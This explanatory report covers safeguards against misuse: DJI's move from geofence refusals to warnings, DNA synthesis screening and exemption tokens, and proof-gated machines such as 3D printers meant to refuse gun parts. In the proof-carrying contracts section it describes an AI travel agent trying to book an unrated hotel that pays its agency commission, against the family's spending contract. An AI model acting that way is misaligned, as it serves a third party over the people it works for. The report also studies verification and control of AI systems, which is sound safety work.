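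A warning may still be enough for many of the pilots Schulman had in mind, because it tells them about the restriction. The change matters most for people who would dismiss a warning but would not bother to get past a refusal. Nobody seems to have measured how many such people there are.

### What is known about flights since then

No published incident figures seem to show whether the change made flying more dangerous. DJI says there was "no evidence of increased risk" in Europe, but its posts give no data.

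Reports of the change often mentioned a DJI drone that damaged an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles in January 2025. The collision happened before the change, so the change cannot have caused it. The collision is more relevant to tracing pilots, which DJI presents as part of the reason refusal is no longer needed. Since early 2024 most drones in the United States have had to broadcast a signal called Remote ID, which works like a licence plate. But C-UAS Hub's *DJI removes geofencing allowing operators to enter restricted airspace* notes that drones weighing less than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) are exempt, and the one in Los Angeles was that light. The FBI expected to have to find its pilot by ordinary investigation. AOPA, an association of aircraft pilots, wrote that Remote ID lets the authorities investigate violations "theoretically, at least".

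DJI removed the refusals in Europe in stages, which would allow a fairly good test of their effect. Belgium, Germany and France changed in January 2024, Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg in June, and the remaining EU countries in January 2025. Researchers could compare drone sightings near airports during 2024 in the first and last groups. If sightings rose by 20% in the first group and 15% in the last, the removal could explain only about a quarter of the first group's increase.

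A before-and-after comparison in the United States would be harder to interpret because Remote ID became compulsory only ten months before the warnings replaced refusals, and US communications regulators have since stopped authorising new foreign-made drone models. The law firm Akin (2026) explains that shops can still sell models authorised earlier, but the ban will gradually change which drones Americans fly.

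### Screening orders for DNA

A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA can send the sequence, a string of letters, to a company that builds the molecule. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) reports that short pieces can arrive within 24 hours and whole genes in about a week. Some laboratories can make DNA themselves with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser. Most of this DNA is for ordinary research and medicine, but someone could also order DNA that matches a dangerous virus or encodes a toxin.

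The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of DNA suppliers, introduced screening measures in 2009, and the US health department published recommendations in 2010. Suppliers are meant to compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer is a legitimate user. Consortium members handle an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024).

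Baum and colleagues compare DNA screening with printers that refuse to print money, and name three complications. Scientists regularly discover new viruses, so the blocklist needs frequent updates. The list could also help someone cause harm, whereas a banknote detector reveals nothing as dangerous. Customers want to keep their orders private because a sequence may be a trade secret. Gun-blocking printers face the same three problems.

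SecureDNA is a free system that automatically checks DNA orders and accepts them, accepts them with an alert, or denies them. For a DNA synthesis company, the result is only advice, since its staff can review the order and contact the customer. A benchtop machine has no one available to do this, so a denial is final. A computer costing about $50 can run the machine's part of the check, so limited computing power is less of an obstacle than it is for 3D printers.

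The team tested SecureDNA on more than 150,000 real sequences from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. The system denied 0.41% of them, and the team estimates that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would initially be denied. Every denied sequence was closely related to the hazard it had matched, so the team reports no random false alarms. Some of the denied sequences must still have been for legitimate work, because researchers need DNA from dangerous viruses to develop vaccines and tests.

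The trial is less informative about misses, because a sample of normal business is unlikely to contain many dangerous orders. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) confirms that a 2025 study led by Microsoft researchers found gaps in screening tools, and that the tools' developers then updated them.

Google DeepMind has also tried something closer to the central banks' approach. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes the company's proof of concept for watermarking AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. As with banknotes, whoever makes the design would have to add the mark.

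### Checking an order without seeing it

SecureDNA checks a coded version of each order against a coded version of its blocklist, so neither side has to show the other its sequences. Ordinary hashes would not keep short sequences secret, because a computer could hash every possibility until it found a match. The system therefore adds a secret key, held on separate servers that help compute the codes without having access to the sequences.

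In its usual form, this technique has three steps:

1. The customer's side turns part of the order into a number *M* and raises it to a random power β. It sends the result to the key server, which does not know β and so cannot work out *M*.
2. The key server raises the number it received to its own secret power *k* and returns the answer.
3. The customer's side reverses the effect of β. This leaves *M* to the power *k*, which it sends to the database to compare with codes made from the blocklist in the same way.

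All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number. Suppose the prime is 23, *M* is 4, β is 5 and *k* is 3. The customer's side calculates 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 12. The key server calculates 12³ = 1,728, which leaves 3. Raising this to the power 9 reverses β here, and 3⁹ = 19,683 leaves 18. Coding *M* directly gives the same result, since 4³ = 64 also leaves 18. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work backwards to the secret powers.

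SecureDNA also divides the key among several servers. In an example from Baum and colleagues, any three of five servers can compute a code together, but the shares held by two reveal nothing about the key. The database sends back a signed, dated statement that it checked the order against a particular version of the blocklist, which the supplier can keep as evidence that it screened the order.

This partly answers EFF's objection that owners of gun-blocking printers would have to upload their designs for checking. But the method would be difficult to copy for 3D printing because the codes reveal only exact matches. SecureDNA gets around this by storing predicted variants of dangerous sequences in advance, whereas a gun part's shape can vary continuously.

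### Certificates for permitted exceptions

A laboratory developing a poultry vaccine may need DNA from dangerous strains of bird flu. Suppliers often deal with such orders by asking the customer's biosafety officer, the person who oversees work with hazardous organisms, whether the laboratory has permission. SecureDNA replaces the enquiry with a certificate called an exemption token:

1. The researcher selects the organism or gene from a menu and sends a request to the biosafety officer.
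2. The officer approves the request and signs it with a digital key.
3. The researcher attaches the token to an order and confirms their identity with a small security device, which costs $20 to $30, or a one-time code.
4. The system checks the signatures and ignores any match to a hazard named on the token. It still refuses other hazards.
5. The system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal department.

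The local officer's signature counts because a national biosafety authority has certified the officer, and the SecureDNA Foundation has certified that authority. An officer can also approve a whole laboratory, whose head then certifies each member. The system can follow this chain of signatures back to the foundation, so it does not need a record of every researcher.

These tokens are more flexible than a signature on a single file. A token covers a person or laboratory and a class of hazards, so the vaccine researchers can revise their sequence repeatedly without asking for permission again.

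A similar certificate would have helped the designer Jason Sheldon when Photoshop blocked his authorised work with banknotes. It could also let a licensed gunsmith print gun parts on an ordinary gated printer. New York's exemption instead lets the gunsmith buy a printer with no gate.

It would be less help to someone whose coat hook resembles a gun part. Biosafety officers already review what laboratories work on, but no official reviews what people print at home, and the coat hook's owner would not know they needed a certificate until the printer refused.

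A token also proves only that someone gave permission, not what the researcher intends to do with the DNA. The notifications provide some protection, because the head of a laboratory would hear about an order placed with a stolen device. Baum and colleagues tested the screening on real orders but do not report a trial of the tokens in working laboratories.

### The rules in late 2026

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces US screening policy from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a revised version in 2023. The revision, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommended that makers of benchtop machines check sequences before synthesis and verify their customers. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences in April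 2024. An executive order in May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace that framework.

The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements. Anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and use a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers had mainly vouched for themselves, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

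The policy also requires a benchtop machine to refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions set by NIST. New York and California want something very similar from 3D printers. But suppliers had been screening DNA for 17 years before this policy, whereas the two states passed their laws before any printer maker had shown that its detector worked on most gun parts.

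A researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that it also applies only to new benchtop machines, and encourages but does not require manufacturers to take back old ones. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt, a co-creator of SecureDNA, also welcomed the policy and hoped that companies would extend screening to all their customers.

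Congress could require screening. NTI, which campaigns for stronger biosecurity rules, wants it to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law covering every supplier. Major US synthesis companies support a market-wide law because firms that screen now compete with firms that avoid the cost. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in a June 2026 letter. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 must be reintroduced.

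Even the system's supporters think much remains to be done. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this area. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate customers to keep getting DNA cheaply and easily.

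*UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), published by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), sets out what the government expects of suppliers, laboratories and makers of benchtop machines. DSIT and RAND Europe have also invited suppliers to take part in a survey on how they are implementing screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel initiatives in the EU and New Zealand. She expects US rules to influence suppliers elsewhere even without an international agreement, because companies that want American customers will have to meet them.

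## Would requiring a proof work better than recognising forbidden designs?

A 3D printer that required a proof would enforce an exact rule more reliably than a recogniser can, and its owner could use any slicer that produced valid proofs. But the printer would not be much better at stopping gun parts, because nobody has defined exactly what makes an object a gun part. Proofs are more promising for machines that make only a few kinds of thing.

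### Programs that carry a proof

The idea comes from software. An operating system sometimes has to run a small program written by a stranger, and a faulty one could crash the whole computer. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, required the stranger to prove that the program was safe. They tested this on packet filters, which pick out the network messages that an application needs. Each filter came with a formal proof that it obeyed the operating system's published safety policy. The computer checked the proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and then ran the filter at full speed without monitoring it.

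*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes the general method. The recipient of a program publishes a policy, and the program's author supplies a proof that the program obeys it. The author does the hard work, because proofs are usually difficult to find but easy to check. The recipient has to trust only the policy and the checker, and a simple checker is only a couple of pages of code.

Necula thought signatures gave weaker protection, because even a trusted programmer can make mistakes or act maliciously. If someone alters a proof-carrying program on its way to the recipient, the check will usually fail. If it passes, the altered program still obeys the policy, so the recipient can safely run it.

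One of Necula's policies required a program to read only valid memory locations. Proofs suit this kind of rule well because the program and the danger are both inside the computer. The policy for packet filters was similar, and it did not require a filter to pick out the right messages.

### From programs to machines

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose extending this method to machines, mainly out of concern about AI that becomes more intelligent than people. They want dangerous equipment to act only under a "provable contract", meaning secure hardware that checks each action against a formal specification before allowing it. They call equipment controlled in this way "provably compliant hardware". For example, DNA synthesisers would not operate and drones would not fly without a proof of safety. They also mention robots and "manufacturing centers", but not 3D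 printers.

A provable contract can accept certificates other than proofs, including digital signatures. A printer that ran only signed files could therefore count as having a provable contract, even if nobody had proved anything about the objects it made.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a superintelligent AI cannot prove a false statement. They add, citing Gödel's completeness theorem, that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI might find it. Both arguments concern a property that someone has already stated, so a valid proof gives no protection against a danger that the statement leaves out.

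*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into three parts. A world model describes what an AI system's actions would do, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a 3D printer, the world model would have to predict what object a toolpath produces and, ideally, how that object would behave. Where a full proof isn't achievable, the verifier can instead establish an upper limit on the probability of harm.

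Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two uses for proof in DNA synthesis. The more ambitious is an AI system that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a set limit. The other is a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is much easier to specify because someone can list the pathogens, but it does not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

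Recent work mostly applies the method to AI agents, programs that use AI to carry out tasks such as bookings and payments. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, put a program called the Airlock between an agent and its tools. In their example, a family allows a travel agency's AI agent to spend up to €2,000 and to book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency commission. It cannot prove that this booking meets the contract, so the Airlock refuses it without having to work out why the agent chose that hotel.

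In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), the gate uses an automatic solver to check whether each action is consistent with a set of safety rules, so the agent does not have to write a proof. If the solver has incomplete information, this test is weaker than the one Ciliberto and colleagues use, which requires a proof covering every case their model allows. An action can pass the solver's check because it is consistent with the rules in one possible situation, even if it would break them in another.

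No one seems to have built a 3D printer that requires a proof before printing. The closest work is on computer-controlled cutting machines and on the meaning of printer toolpaths, and both help in working out what such a printer could check.

### How a printer would check a job

Adapted to a 3D printer, the procedure would have five steps:

1. The manufacturer or a regulator publishes the specification, and the manufacturer stores a copy in the printer.
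2. The owner's computer slices the design, produces the toolpath and writes a proof that the toolpath meets the specification.
3. The printer receives both. It uses the toolpath and its own copy of the specification to write out the exact statement that the proof must establish.
4. A small checking program goes through the proof. Each line must be an accepted assumption or follow from earlier lines by an accepted rule, and the last line must be the statement from step 3.
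5. If every line passes, the printer runs that toolpath. Otherwise it refuses and reports which line failed.

Without the third step, the owner's computer could supply both the statement and the proof, and send a valid proof of something irrelevant, such as 2 + 2 = 4. This is why Necula's recipient and the Airlock both work out the statement themselves.

This design has an advantage over the one EFF expects from manufacturers, in which the printer accepts only toolpaths signed by the manufacturer's own slicer. A proof-gated printer does not need a trusted slicer. An owner could use an open-source slicer, modify it, or write a new one, and the printer would accept any toolpath with a valid proof. The owner's computer would also do most of the calculation, which would help with printers that have little processing power.

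### One coat hook, four specifications

Suppose someone wants to print a coat hook. What the proof would be worth depends on the specification stored in the printer.

| Specification | Can anyone state it exactly? | What a proof would establish | Harm it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toolpath stays within set motion and temperature limits | Yes | The commands keep the nozzle in its working space and below its maximum temperature | Any gun part that fits in the printer |
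| The file is on a signed approved list | Yes | The approver accepted this exact file | Harmful files that the approver accepted by mistake |
| The shape is at least a set distance from every library design | Yes, after someone chooses the library, the measure of distance and a model of how toolpaths become shapes | The hook differs from every listed design by at least that distance | New gun parts, and old ones that someone has changed enough |
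| The object cannot serve as a gun part | Not at present | Nothing, until someone supplies a definition | Whatever the definition omits |

**Motion and temperature.** Suppose the printer works inside a cube 200 mm wide and its nozzle must not exceed 250°C. If the toolpath sends the nozzle to points (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*, *zᵢ*) at temperatures *Tᵢ*, the specification is:

0 ≤ xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ ≤ 200 and Tᵢ ≤ 250, for every i

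For a straight move, the program only has to check the two ends, because every point between them has coordinates between theirs. An arc needs further checks because it can leave the cube even when both ends are inside. For example, a half circle from (190, 80) to (190, 120), centred on (190, 100), can reach *x* = 210, which is 10 mm outside the cube.

A printer could do these sums without a proof. Proofs are more useful when the machine has to avoid obstacles. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (Lee, 2026) proposes that an AI system write the instructions for a cutting machine, which receives them only after a prover has shown that the tool will not hit anything. The prover divides the workspace into small cells and checks that the tool never enters a cell containing an obstacle, such as a clamp. It treats the tool as larger than it is to allow for physical inaccuracy. If a round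 clamp has a radius of 20 mm, the cutter has a radius of 3 mm and the allowance is 0.5 mm, the centre of the cutter must stay at least 23.5 mm from the centre of the clamp. When a proof fails, the prover reports the line of code and the region where the collision would happen, so the AI can try another route.

This kind of rule protects the machine and its operator, but it would let through the coat hook and any gun part of a similar size. A proof about the temperatures in a toolpath also does not cover the nozzle's real temperature if the sensor is faulty.

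The printer can check that a file is approved without storing the whole list of approved files. The approver computes a hash of each file, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until one hash remains, which the approver signs. A list of a million files takes 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The printer can then confirm that the coat hook's file is on the list if the file comes with 20 other hashes, which take up 640 bytes if each is 32 bytes. If the approver later finds a mistake, it has to sign a new list and make printers stop accepting the old one.

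As with any signature, the approver may still have made a mistake.

A printer receives movement instructions, so the specification first has to define what shape they produce. *Formalizing Linear Motion G-Code for Invariant Checking and Differential Testing* (He, Nandi and Pai, 2025) represents each straight printing move as a cuboid and the object as all the cuboids together. With a 0.4 mm nozzle and 0.2 mm layers, a 10 mm move becomes a cuboid measuring 10.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 mm. He, Nandi and Pai designed this method to find printing errors and tested it on 58 real designs.

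The definition shows that people can describe a printed shape exactly, but it would have to be stricter before a printer could use it to refuse gun parts. It covers only straight moves, and its formal rules ignore how much plastic each command pushes out, so the shape in the proof could differ from the printed one. This is a small problem when an honest user is looking for mistakes, but a larger one when someone is trying to get a gun part past the check.

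Suppose that somebody fixes this, and measures distance by comparing D2 histograms, which count the distances between pairs of points on an object's surface. The specification could then be:

D(object, Lⱼ) ≥ 0.20, for every design Lⱼ in the library

Here are three invented cases. The coat hook is 0.27 from the nearest design in the library, so a proof exists and the printer makes the hook. An S-shaped wall hanger is only 0.15 from a gun part, so the statement is false, no proof exists, and the printer refuses a harmless object. A new kind of gun part is 0.35 from the nearest design, so its designer can supply a valid proof and print it. A recogniser using the same library and threshold would make the same two mistakes.

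People would also design objects to pass the test. Dalrymple and colleagues warn about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Someone who knew the formula could keep changing a forbidden part until its distance reached 0.20, and the proof would then be valid.

**Serving as a gun part.** Written out, this specification might be:

for every finish F and every set of parts A, the object after F, combined with A, does not work as a gun

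*F* is any work done on the object after printing. To prove this, somebody would have to define "work as a gun" for every material and mechanism, and then decide which finishing work and other parts to consider. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling unpredictable people by listing possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check all of them. If the list includes filing and drilling, the printer would have to refuse any large enough block of plastic, because someone could carve a gun part from it. A thick coat hook might fail too. If the list leaves out filing and drilling, someone could print a nearly finished gun part.

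### What a proof would fix

A gate can let a forbidden object through because it applies its specification wrongly, or because the object meets the specification. Proofs can almost eliminate the first kind of failure but have no effect on the second.

Let *v* be the share of gun parts that violate the specification, and let *e* be the share of those that the gate lets through by mistake. The share of all gun parts that get printed is:

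printed = v·e + (1 − v)

Suppose the rule forbids 60% of gun parts because they are too close to a design in the library, and faulty software lets through 5% of those. Then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 = 43% of gun parts get printed. A proof gate reduces the software's error rate, *e*, to nearly zero, but the 40% of parts that the rule doesn't cover still get printed. If the rule covered 90% of gun parts and the software still let through 5% of those, 14.5% would get printed, so improving the rule would help far more than proving that jobs comply with it.

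Ciliberto and colleagues accept this limit for contracts, writing that enforcing an agreement "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing". This was hardly a problem for Necula's memory rule, because reading forbidden memory was itself the harm he wanted to prevent. A gun-blocking rule has to use a proxy for the harm, such as shape.

Writing the rule down exactly and publishing it also lets outsiders examine and debate it, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out. If the limit is 0.20, makers of wall hangers can show that it blocks their products and argue for a different limit. Nobody can challenge a neural network's decisions so precisely if its makers keep it secret.

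A gun library is awkward to publish, though, since it would consist of gun designs. New York's would be confidential, and an owner who cannot see the library cannot prove that a coat hook is far from everything in it. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a method that could partly solve this problem, using short certificates to show that an action meets an agreed condition. A verifier can check a certificate without seeing all the private data behind it. A company with access to the library could compare the hook with every design and issue a certificate, which the printer could check without access to the designs. But the owner would have to send the hook's design to that company, and privacy was one of the main objections to gun-blocking printers.

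### Allowlists and narrow machines

Despite the gap between specification and harm, a designer can choose a rule strict enough that every job it permits is safe, though it will also refuse many safe jobs. Dalrymple and colleagues call such specifications "conservative". In the formula above, a conservative specification makes *v* equal to 1, and the safe jobs it refuses count as false blocks.

An allowlist works this way if the approver examines each file carefully. Proofs could make it less restrictive by letting an approver accept a family of designs at once. For example, the approver might approve a template for coat hooks 40 to 120 mm long and 4 to 10 mm thick. An owner who wanted a hook 73 mm long and 6.5 mm thick could then send a proof that the toolpath followed the template with those measurements. Someone with a completely original design would still have to wait for approval.

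A conservative rule is easier to write for a machine with a narrow purpose. A dental laboratory's printer could accept only designs that lie entirely within 5 mm of the surface of a patient's scanned tooth. As long as the scan was genuine, that would rule out most objects other than crowns. The laboratory would lose very little because it only wants to make crowns, but a similar rule would remove most of a printer's value for someone who bought it to invent things.

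Tegmark and Omohundro answer the objection that nobody can formally specify "Don't harm humans" by arguing that proofs would already be valuable for simple rules. One example, from computer security, is that nobody should be able to access a computer without valid credentials. This is a good reason to use proofs in computer security, but it doesn't give a general-purpose printer a usable definition of a gun part.

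Banknotes are closer to the easy cases, because a central bank can put a mark on them for machines to find. "The image does not contain this mark" is a fairly exact rule, and most copies of a protected note would break it. But a proof would add little unless the detector was unreliable.

### Would better models of the world help?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, doubts that anyone can prove much about events outside a computer. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check that internal bugs would not make its software fail, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

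Dickson's main example is DNA. To prove that a new virus was harmless, someone would have to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

A commenter on the essay objected that Dickson was attacking the wrong proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues had also suggested a narrower goal, a synthesiser that cannot make listed pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body. The objection is fair, but the narrower goal is less useful against new threats. Much of this disagreement is about which specification a proof should satisfy. The narrow DNA rule is like the library rule for coat hooks, while the broad one is like the rule that an object must not serve as a gun part.

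Dickson's argument from complexity is weaker for guns than for viruses. Engineers can already simulate how a plastic part bends under a load, and a future model might reliably predict whether a given assembly would work. But the printer would still need to know what the assembly was. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in a footnote, saying that even a perfect model of physics is not enough without facts about the situation at hand. For a printed part, those facts include which other parts the owner has and what the owner plans to do with them.

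A world model can at least allow for its own errors. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of *n* steps, a plan that someone has proved safe according to the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

EFF's sample toolpath has 173,490 lines. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong about each line, the guarantee for the whole print holds with a probability of only about 84%. At one in 100 million, the probability is about 99.8%. Long jobs therefore need very accurate models, even for a rule as simple as keeping the nozzle inside a cube.

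Researchers disagree about how much to expect from models learned from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI agents should learn models that people can formally analyse, and cites measurements of how far such models departed from reality. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a system safe, because errors can also arise in how the system observes, plans or carries out an action.

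In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification and wants it to be one of several approaches to AI safety, but thinks many papers substantially exaggerate what it can do. The coat hook supports this view, since we could realistically prove something about the nozzle's movements but not about every possible use of the hook.

Even with a good model, someone could defeat the checker by physically tampering with it. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want secure hardware to erase its secret keys when it detects interference, but Dickson doubts that buyers could confirm that their machine matched the one in the proof. Someone could also assemble a forbidden object from several permitted parts.

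### Cheaper proofs

In the 1990s, the main practical difficulty was the effort of writing proofs, as Necula and Lee said in their first paper. Necula also doubted that his method of finding proofs would work for large programs. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro cited an AI system that had proved 82.6% of the theorems in the MetaMath library, and they expected rapid progress.

AI now writes machine-checked proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Ciliberto and colleagues see this as one of the developments that make their system possible. In their design, an agent writes its proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. If a proof is rejected, the agent can revise it much as a programmer fixes an error.

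This greatly weakens the objection that proofs take too much effort, but effort was never the main obstacle for gun-blocking printers. A proof that every move stays inside a cube is long but routine, because the same short argument works for nearly every line. The library rule is mostly arithmetic. A better prover can't help with the fourth specification until someone defines a gun part.

Dickson made much the same point in 2024. He expected AI to help with proving theorems, but thought the harder problems were building the model and writing the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that AI could propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two of them give different results. For example, if two definitions of a gun part classified a pipe fitting differently, an AI system could find the fitting and show it to the people writing the rule before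 any printer refused to make it. Those people would still have to decide which definition was right.

### How New York's rule compares

New York's law also makes refusal the default, but under it a detector's decision is enough, even if it is wrong, whereas a proof-gated printer would require a proof.

Ciliberto and colleagues allow something similar in their contracts for conditions too vague to write as a formula, such as whether a hotel suits a family. The two sides can appoint an "expert", which may be an AI model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its answer as true. The agent then proves that the expert gave the hotel a high enough rating. A printer could use a gun detector as its expert. The proof would show that the detector had cleared the coat hook, so it would be only as trustworthy as the detector.

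Refusing by default also achieves less than it seems to when the rule is about forbidden designs. A gun part that resembles nothing in the library would pass a proof gate that used the library rule, just as it would pass a detector that worked only by comparison. An allowlist would block the part until an approver had looked at it.

New York's working group could still recommend that printers accept a toolpath from any slicer that proves it ran an approved detector on that toolpath. Printer owners would then have a wider choice of software, but the detector would miss the same gun parts as before.
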